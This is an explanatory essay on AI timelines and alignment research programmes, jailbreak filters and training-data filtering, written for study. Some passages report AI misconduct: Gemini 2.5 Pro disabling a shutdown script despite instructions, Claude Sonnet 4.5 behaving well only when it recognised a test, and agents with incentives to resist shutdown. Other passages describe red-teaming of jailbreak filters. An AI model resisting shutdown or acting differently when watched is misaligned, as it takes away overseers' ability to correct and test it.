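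Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, but models with similar loss can differ in capability. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. They had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The loss data therefore show that one part of AI development has sped up, but not when AI will become dangerous.

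### The case for longer timelines

The faster fall in loss may be temporary. A LessWrong user argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, with spare computing power to use. On this account, the steep fall would end once OpenAI caught up. A METR note of 5 December gives some support for caution. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

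Other trends could slow too. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that this horizon was growing about tenfold a year, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The post still gave a median of three years to AGI. In the model, a median of three years means an average of 4.3, because a few long waits pull the average up, and the simple and complex solutions are equal at almost exactly that average.

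Serial time may also hold back AI development. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of improving a robot factory, where each improvement has to be identified, built and tested, and several rounds may have to follow one another. Adding researchers, even AI ones, can't remove the wait unless something such as an accurate simulator lets them divide up the work. The same tools might shorten alignment research, though, so these delays could lengthen both r and d.

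Bold forecasts of AI progress have often failed. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The AI Futures Project's scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised their estimate to about 75%.

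However, most people have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

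Todd's results are consistent with the ledger's. Three of the ledger's four missed forecasts came from company leaders, the only group Todd found too optimistic. He advises expecting what they promise in six months to take six to 18 months. But his evidence comes mostly from benchmarks and revenue, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. An AI can also do well on mathematics tests without being able to cause a catastrophe.

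In the base case, the complex solution is better if the average wait for dangerous AI is at least five years, so the sceptics don't need to show that it is decades away. The November forecasts imply a shorter wait, but they come from a small group whose estimates changed a lot in three months, so d could plausibly be above or below the threshold.

### Disputes that may outlast the chance to act

Evidence about the danger may also come too late. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues this in a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and it reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he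 expects to stay open until it is too late to change course. He concludes that people must act without settling them and should pause AI development now.

According to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving also names four skills a superintelligent AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between AI agents. He thinks these are very close to the abilities that companies train for on purpose. If he is right, developers could build a dangerous system without aiming for anything unusual. Whether the system would use those skills against people depends on its motivations, which people disagree about.

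His argument bears on when to adopt simple measures. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very late, so proof that alignment is hard might not come in time. A government might reasonably want that proof before it imposes a burdensome measure, but if it waits, it could end up with neither the simple measure nor the complex one.

But uncertainty alone isn't enough to choose a measure. Somebody who shares Irving's uncertainty but worries about the downsides of a pause might prefer to spend more on research. Irving supports both. An earlier profile, TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, reports that he thinks alignment is solvable but that progress has been slow. He is now chief scientist and a co-founder of Resolution, which researches the alignment of superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers and global problems, he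 said he expects that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years.

### Is a late solution worthless?

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. The first AGI might not cause a catastrophe immediately, and in a soft takeoff people would have time to keep correcting it. Suppose that a solution still works fully if it arrives within g years after dangerous AI. The chance that the research is in time becomes:

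1 − (r/(r + d)) × e<sup>−g/r</sup>

With r = 10 and d = 3, the complex solution needs a grace period of only eleven months to be as valuable as the simple one, or nearly three years with the two-year minimum. The result that favoured the weak measure is therefore fragile, because it depends heavily on the length of any grace period.

Soares expects a handful of years at most between early AGI and disaster. He thinks that several groups would make the key discoveries at about the same time, that researchers would publish too much, and that poor security would let others steal the rest. The interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* suggests that a grace period might end when models reach human level. Until then, people can usually judge models' work and correct their mistakes, but afterwards models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. A solution found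 after that point might be correct but hard to apply, because people could no longer check whether it had worked.

Some plans rely on a grace period. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a long global pause but describes a fallback for a world that can't agree on one. The leading companies that care about alignment would pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, perhaps two or six months, and use their most advanced AIs for alignment research. He calls this plan dangerous. At the ordinary speed of research, six months would raise the chance of success in the base case only from 23% to 27%, so the plan depends on AI making the research much faster.

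Unfinished research can also be useful. A commenter on Soares's note argued that a "craft" of alignment, without a complete theory, might be good enough for AI within a certain range of ability. There is some evidence of partial success. Greenblatt told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that basic methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise more capable AI, had worked better than he expected. In the base case, the complex solution matches the simple one if research that AI overtakes still produces measures that remove about 9% of the risk.

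Some safety research, such as a proof that a system is safe, may provide no protection if it is left unfinished. Partial progress in interpretability is more useful, since a tool that catches only some deception still helps. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, as doubting that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Nanda still thinks that helping with the systems that come before it "would be enough to justify investment". He also warns that failing to find misalignment with these tools "tells us little", so partial results could make people too confident.

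Research that will probably be late can still be worth doing if enough is at stake. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up his research to work on AI safety soon after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, and founded an institute for mathematicians to do the same. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports that Tsimerman admits an international treaty would probably do far more than better mathematical foundations, especially in the short term. But Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of human extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

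## How long have the strong research programmes taken so far?

An average of ten years for a complex solution is an assumption, so this section compares it with four well-known programmes that have looked for strong solutions: agent foundations, mechanistic interpretability, guaranteed safe AI, and the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The two oldest began more than ten years ago. None of the four has produced what its founders hoped for, but all have produced something useful.

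### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to which Soares and Yudkowsky belong, has changed course several times. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, an attempt to understand mathematically what a reliable and well-aligned agent would be.

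MIRI announced its agenda for this work in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explains the approach by comparing it with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. The whole tree is far too large to build, but it defines the problem that practical chess programs solve approximately. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for intelligence in general. Without one, they thought, developers would know only that a system had passed its tests, and would have no good reason to expect it to behave well outside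 them.

They chose six topics:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: how an ideal agent would choose what to do.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent hasn't had time to prove or disprove.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason reliably about another agent more intelligent than itself, such as its own successor.
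- Error tolerance: how to build an agent that lets people correct their mistakes in its design.
- Value specification: how an agent can learn what to value.

The first topic starts from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. An ideal predictor sees a sequence of bits and considers every program that could be producing them. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of about 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler explanations count for more. But in this theory, the predictor is outside the world it predicts. A real AI runs on a computer inside that world, so it should consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody knew how to define that set of worlds or weigh its members. Goals raise a related problem. A programmer could tell an AI to make diamond and define diamond by its atomic structure, but if the AI came to model the world with quantum physics, it would have to work out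 what counts as an atom in the new model.

Error tolerance proved difficult even for a shutdown button. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) summarises a result by Soares and others about an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for outcomes. The agent has a reason to resist a shutdown if it gets too little utility from one, and a reason to make people press the button if it gets too much. Programmers can set the utilities so that the agent is indifferent, but then it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

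The programme's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty. The statement that the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7 is either true or false, but an agent that hasn't calculated the digit should give it a probability of about 10%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats such probabilities as prices. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent will buy or sell shares on day n at the price P<sub>n</sub>(φ). The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited sum. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

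If the agent kept pricing every statement that some distant digit is 7 at 30 cents, a trader could sell it shares day after day and make money without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents for digits it can't yet calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other desirable properties from the same definition, including that the agent comes to trust its own reasoning. But *Logical Induction* (2016), the main paper, compares the result to Solomonoff's ideal theory rather than to the efficient methods engineers use, and calls logical induction "a first step" towards models of agents that reason about themselves.

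MIRI didn't work on agent foundations alone for long. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of the institute's research time would go to a second agenda, on machine learning. In 2017 MIRI began a third programme, most of it unpublished, to find a basis for AI that didn't depend on the usual way of training neural networks. Soares said in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this third programme had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. But he thought the work was too slow for a field "working under a deadline", and that researchers in that situation were better off giving up and trying something else.

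By January 2024, MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone's alignment research would succeed in time, even though the median estimate in an autumn 2023 poll of most of the institute's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. The leaders made policy and public communication their priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They considered that "very unlikely to save us" too, but more likely to work than any of their other plans.

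The agent foundations team left MIRI that June to continue as independent researchers. According to the institute's June newsletter (MIRI, 2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI had therefore stopped looking for a complex solution and adopted the measure Turchin used as his example of a simple one.

In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) describes a communications team of about seven, a governance team that has drafted an international agreement, and a small amount of remaining alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. A more recent post listed under MIRI Updates is a memo, revised in October 2026, on China's willingness to take part in global AI governance. Some of the former team's research continues on a small scale. In *Understanding Trust project update*, Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI,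 reports that he supervised four people on a project in spring 2025 and finished a paper with two of them.

A commenter on the 2024 strategy thought MIRI was giving up too soon. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. A problem can look hopeless until somebody finds the right concepts. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and then special relativity arrived quite suddenly.

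MIRI's budget supports part of this objection. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its work from 2019 to 2024. Its history shows that a small group couldn't lay the foundations in about ten years, but is much weaker evidence of what a larger, more varied field could do. However, if Soares is right about serial time, the larger field might not have been much faster.

### Mechanistic interpretability

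Mechanistic interpretability starts from existing networks. If researchers could read what a network computes, they could look for deception or dangerous goals directly, without relying on how the model behaves in tests. Such a tool would be strong because it could catch a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) dates the start of interpretability research to 2014. For the first six years, the field dealt mainly with image recognition. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, was one of the first to do this work systematically. Researchers found single units that responded to particular things, such as wheels or cars. They could also see how the units fitted together, since the car detector checked for wheels underneath a car.

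Anthropic turned to language models in 2021 and soon ran into the problem that most units in these models respond to many unrelated words and ideas. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic's researchers found that they could separate these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing.

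A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that people train on the first one's internal states. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the activity of one layer. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, in which each entry stands for a possible concept, or "feature", and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following total as small as possible:

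‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first part measures how far the rebuilt x̂ is from x. The second part penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. As a result, only a few features are active at any time, and many of them have a meaning people can recognise. One feature Anthropic found represented music that expresses discontent.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the company had found at most about 3% of them. Researchers had also traced a few "circuits", or chains of features, largely by hand. When somebody asks the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin. Amodei expects a model to contain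 millions of circuits.

Anthropic's chief executive hoped for a kind of brain scan that would reliably find a wide range of problems in even very advanced AI. He said he would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic set itself the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This target is three to eight years earlier than the dates he would bet on, so it seems more like a deadline set by the possible arrival of such AI than a forecast of how long the research would take.

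In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of AGI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models whose results researchers can check.

Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving them and judged the results by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt x with a given number of active features. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the tool to be useful. When the researchers finally tried autoencoders on practical tasks, many of the results were poor. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier based on features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders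 were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The team decided this was useful, but not enough to justify the amount of work going into the technique.

A case from Anthropic encouraged the change. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and did not misbehave when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, after which the rate rose to about 8%. They had used interpretability to repair a safety test without understanding most of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

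In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after people told it to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team didn't need to look inside the model to investigate. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing its task or accepting the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

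Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once hoped for complete reverse-engineering himself. By July 2025, according to the introduction to an interview by Wiblin, he thought that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people cope, provided they combined it with other methods. This is a much weaker solution than Amodei's brain scan, because a deceptive model might use the concepts that the tool missed. Nanda explains his doubts about highly reliable safeguards in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

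Some researchers think the team has given up too much. One commenter on its post argued that nobody could have planned the great breakthroughs in science by asking in advance how they would be useful. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, would have done badly if they had considered only projects likely to work within ten years. The commenter also thought that people in whole parts of AI safety no longer even tried to solve misalignment. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps, and that enough of them could greatly reduce the risk.

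*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach measures success. Researchers compare interpretability tools with black-box methods on the same tasks, even though the interpretability tools have overhead that black-box methods avoid. The work that survives is then whatever did well in the comparison, which may not be the work that taught people most about the model. The DeepMind team partly accepts such criticism. Its members disagree about how much undirected research there should be, but they want some of the field to continue with it. They can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment.

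The two sides agree about most of the facts but disagree about how long there is to wait. The field's twelve-year history doesn't settle this, because it has studied language models for only about five of those years. In late 2026, just before Anthropic's target year, researchers can use interpretability to find some problems in the most advanced models, but nobody can read one completely.

### Guaranteed safe AI

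A third approach tries to prove that what an AI does will be safe, even if people never understand the AI itself. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

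A specification could, for example, require that the AI adds almost nothing to the risk of harm:

P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

where ε is a very small number that people have agreed to accept. The proof can take the form of a certificate. Suppose that engineers find a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most the value of B at the start, because a higher probability would mean that the average of B had risen. If B starts at 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand, however long the system runs. Finding such a function can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. People could therefore let an AI they don't fully trust search for certificates, and rely only on a small checking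 program.

If this worked for powerful AI, it would be one of the strongest solutions proposed. Dalrymple's post *A list of core AI safety problems* describes a slightly more modest goal than full alignment. People would specify the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and postpone the harder question of what humanity wants. This avoids some of the difficulty of value learning. But somebody still has to define a catastrophe in terms of physical events and model enough of the world for the proof to be meaningful, because a proof doesn't protect against dangers that the model leaves out.

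The largest attempt so far is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build mathematical tools, train an AI to use them, and show that this "gatekeeper" could guarantee safety in real applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. He hoped success would help persuade the world to use powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

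ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the machine learning, and paid up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals. The winner was to start work at the start of 2026, but ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new model over the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for, and thought he would probably have chosen no winner anyway.

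ARIA later dropped the second phase of its applications work as well and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Its original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and the agency believed events had disproved this. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the focus also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to help AI agents write software and other designs that come with proofs, so that essential systems are harder to attack.

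Faster AI progress made one part of the programme's research unnecessary, but it also left too little time for the agreement that would have made the research a strong solution. Secure software would be very useful, but it wouldn't guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. Ammann still lists as an open question whether people should assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

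#### What a proof used to cost

In cybersecurity, people have already proved some real software correct. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code worked properly.

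The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly two person-years to design and write. Its proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Almost half of that time went into reusable tools and methods, and the team estimated that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take only about six person-years. At these rates, one person could verify between 435 and 1,450 lines of C a year.

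Ammann cites a recent test in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks. At the rates for seL4, proving that program correct would take between 11 and 37 person-years. Larger programs would probably take disproportionately more work, since the effort of proof has tended to grow faster than the size of the software. The effort can still be worthwhile. In a project for DARPA, the research agency of the US military, professional attackers spent long periods trying to break into systems that used verified components such as seL4, including a system on a piloted helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks.

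AI has made proofs easier to find. In November 2025, *Nature* published a paper on a Google DeepMind system that wrote machine-checked proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and by September 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Proof checkers are also good for training such systems. Dalrymple points out that a program can pass a set of tests by cheating, but a proof has to cover every case.

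Even if AI makes proofs easier to produce, the specification remains the main difficulty. The designers of seL4 could say exactly what a kernel should do, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI acting in the world at large. If the specification is wrong, AI will just prove the wrong thing faster. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. Faster proofs could therefore make verified software practical well before they make a superintelligence safe.

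### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

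The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared in December. In it, Collin Burns and colleagues asked what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises, as people would be with a superintelligence. To test this without a superintelligence, they had a small model label examples in place of people, then trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels, which were often wrong. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The results were much worse when the models had to judge which answers people would prefer, where the same approach typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and the strong one. Of the tasks they tried, this one is the closest to how developers actually align models.

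OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when both leaders resigned. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said, according to MIRI's newsletter, that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune (2024) listed eight more safety researchers who had left the company, including its co-founder John Schulman. Counting the two leaders, at least five of the people who wrote the December paper had left by the end of August.

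The company moved the remaining researchers to other teams. In June 2024, after the dissolution, OpenAI published a study in which former members had used a sparse autoencoder to find 16 million features in GPT-4. Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Work on the team's ideas therefore continued, but no longer as a single large effort with a deadline and its own computing power. The four years planned for that effort would have ended in July 2027.

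We can infer little from this history about how long the research would have taken, because the team never got the four years or, by Leike's account, the computing power. It is better evidence that a long programme inside a company is at risk if the company's priorities change.

### What unfinished research can tell us

The four programmes add up to about 25 years of work, counting agent foundations from its 2014 agenda until the team left MIRI. If each had a constant yearly chance of success and an average wait of r years for success, the chance that none would have succeeded by now is e<sup>−25/r</sup>. This chance is less than 1% if the average wait is five years, 8% if it is ten, and 29% if it is 20. An average wait of five years is therefore hard to reconcile with the record, and ten seems somewhat optimistic.

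This is a crude calculation. It gives a year of work by a handful of mathematicians the same weight as a year in which several large companies studied interpretability. It also assumes that progress doesn't speed up as a field grows or as its tools improve.

The sample is also biased. A list of unfinished programmes makes research look slower than it is because it leaves out successes, such as the roughly five years of work that made training on human feedback a standard method. It also leaves out many failures. One commenter thanked Nanda for publicly explaining his team's change of direction because "most people pivot quietly". These biases work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

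Researchers also stopped for reasons other than failure. MIRI's leaders and Dalrymple changed their plans largely because they came to expect powerful AI sooner, and the DeepMind team gives short timelines as one of its reasons for preferring quick results. None of them had shown that the original goal was impossible. If people abandon slow research whenever AI seems close, short timelines also delay the strong solutions. A simple race between two independent waiting times leaves out this effect, so it probably overstates the prospects of slow research. Each group's decision may still have been sensible, since a project that needs 15 years is of little use to somebody who expects to have five.

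The programmes' by-products are the best argument that the time wasn't wasted. In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss AI agents. That influence is hard to measure, and an employee is not a neutral judge. The clearest practical gain comes from interpretability, whose methods let Anthropic repair a safety test on a model it was about to release. These by-products are much weaker than the solutions the researchers were looking for, but they are available now, and people can combine them with the measures already in use.

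| Programme | What success would provide | Method | Began | Delivered so far | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (MIRI) | A mathematical account of why an advanced AI would be safe | Define ideal reasoning and choice, then build systems that approximate them | 2013; agenda in December 2014 | Logical induction; concepts for discussing agents | Team left MIRI in June 2024; a few researchers continue independently |
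| Mechanistic interpretability | Reliable detection of deception and other faults inside a model | Separate a network's activity into features and trace how they interact | 2014; language models from 2021 | Millions of features, some circuits, help with safety tests | Google DeepMind has more modest aims; Anthropic's target is 2027 |
| Guaranteed safe AI (ARIA) | Proof that an AI's actions keep risk below a set limit | World model, safety specification and verifier | Mid-2024 | Early mathematical tools and trial applications | Now focused on verified software and cybersecurity; ends in December 2027 |
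| Superalignment (OpenAI) | A way to align superintelligence by July 2027 | Build an AI that does alignment research | July 2023 | Experiments with weak supervisors; features in GPT-4 | Dissolved in May 2024; former members continue elsewhere |

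## How well do the measures already in use work?

When Turchin called the simple solutions easy and mostly weak in 2015, there were few AI systems to try them on. Researchers have since published tests of several measures on large language models. Filters and cleaner training data mainly make it harder for people to misuse a model. Inoculation prompting and training against scheming are meant to make the model itself behave better.

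### Filters on inputs and outputs

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that defeat this training. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a field. Someone without scientific training would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is little use to them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filters Anthropic developed to guard against universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

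They made the filters in four steps:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. High-school chemistry is on the permitted list, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden one.
2. A language model without training in refusal writes a large number of questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples and add imitations of known jailbreaks.
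4. The researchers use the examples to train two classifiers, which are also language models. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and keeps updating its estimate of the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its filters and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. The company then trained a more practical version and ran automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data. The model refused over 95% of them with the new filters and 14%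 without filters. The new filters increased the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented filters that need far less computation. The final system first checks every conversation with a linear probe, which estimates the probability of harm from ψ, a list of numbers describing the activity inside the guarded model. The estimate is σ(w·ψ + b), where σ is the sigmoid function and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model has to calculate ψ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together.

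The company again paid people to attack the filters, this time with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, in a later version | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
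| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer systems clearly cost less to run, but it is less certain that they are more secure. At the rate for the 2025 design, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one by luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that security improved. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

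Developers now use safeguards of this general kind to decide who gets access to a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. But filters protect a model only while its developer runs it, so they don't help once somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

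### Removing dangerous material from training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, even a person who has the weights can't extract it from the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce such models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They worked at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the University of Oxford, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models).

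One method of filtering dangerous biology out of training data begins with a list of terms that often occur in texts about it. A program searches every document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two and stay in. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates too likely to be dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

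The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models got all the data and others got filtered data. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two listed terms, or 8% to 9% of the total. The researchers then tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They discarded some questions because models could guess the answers. On the original test, picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time.

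On the harder version of the test, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but on other subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. They substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Older safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

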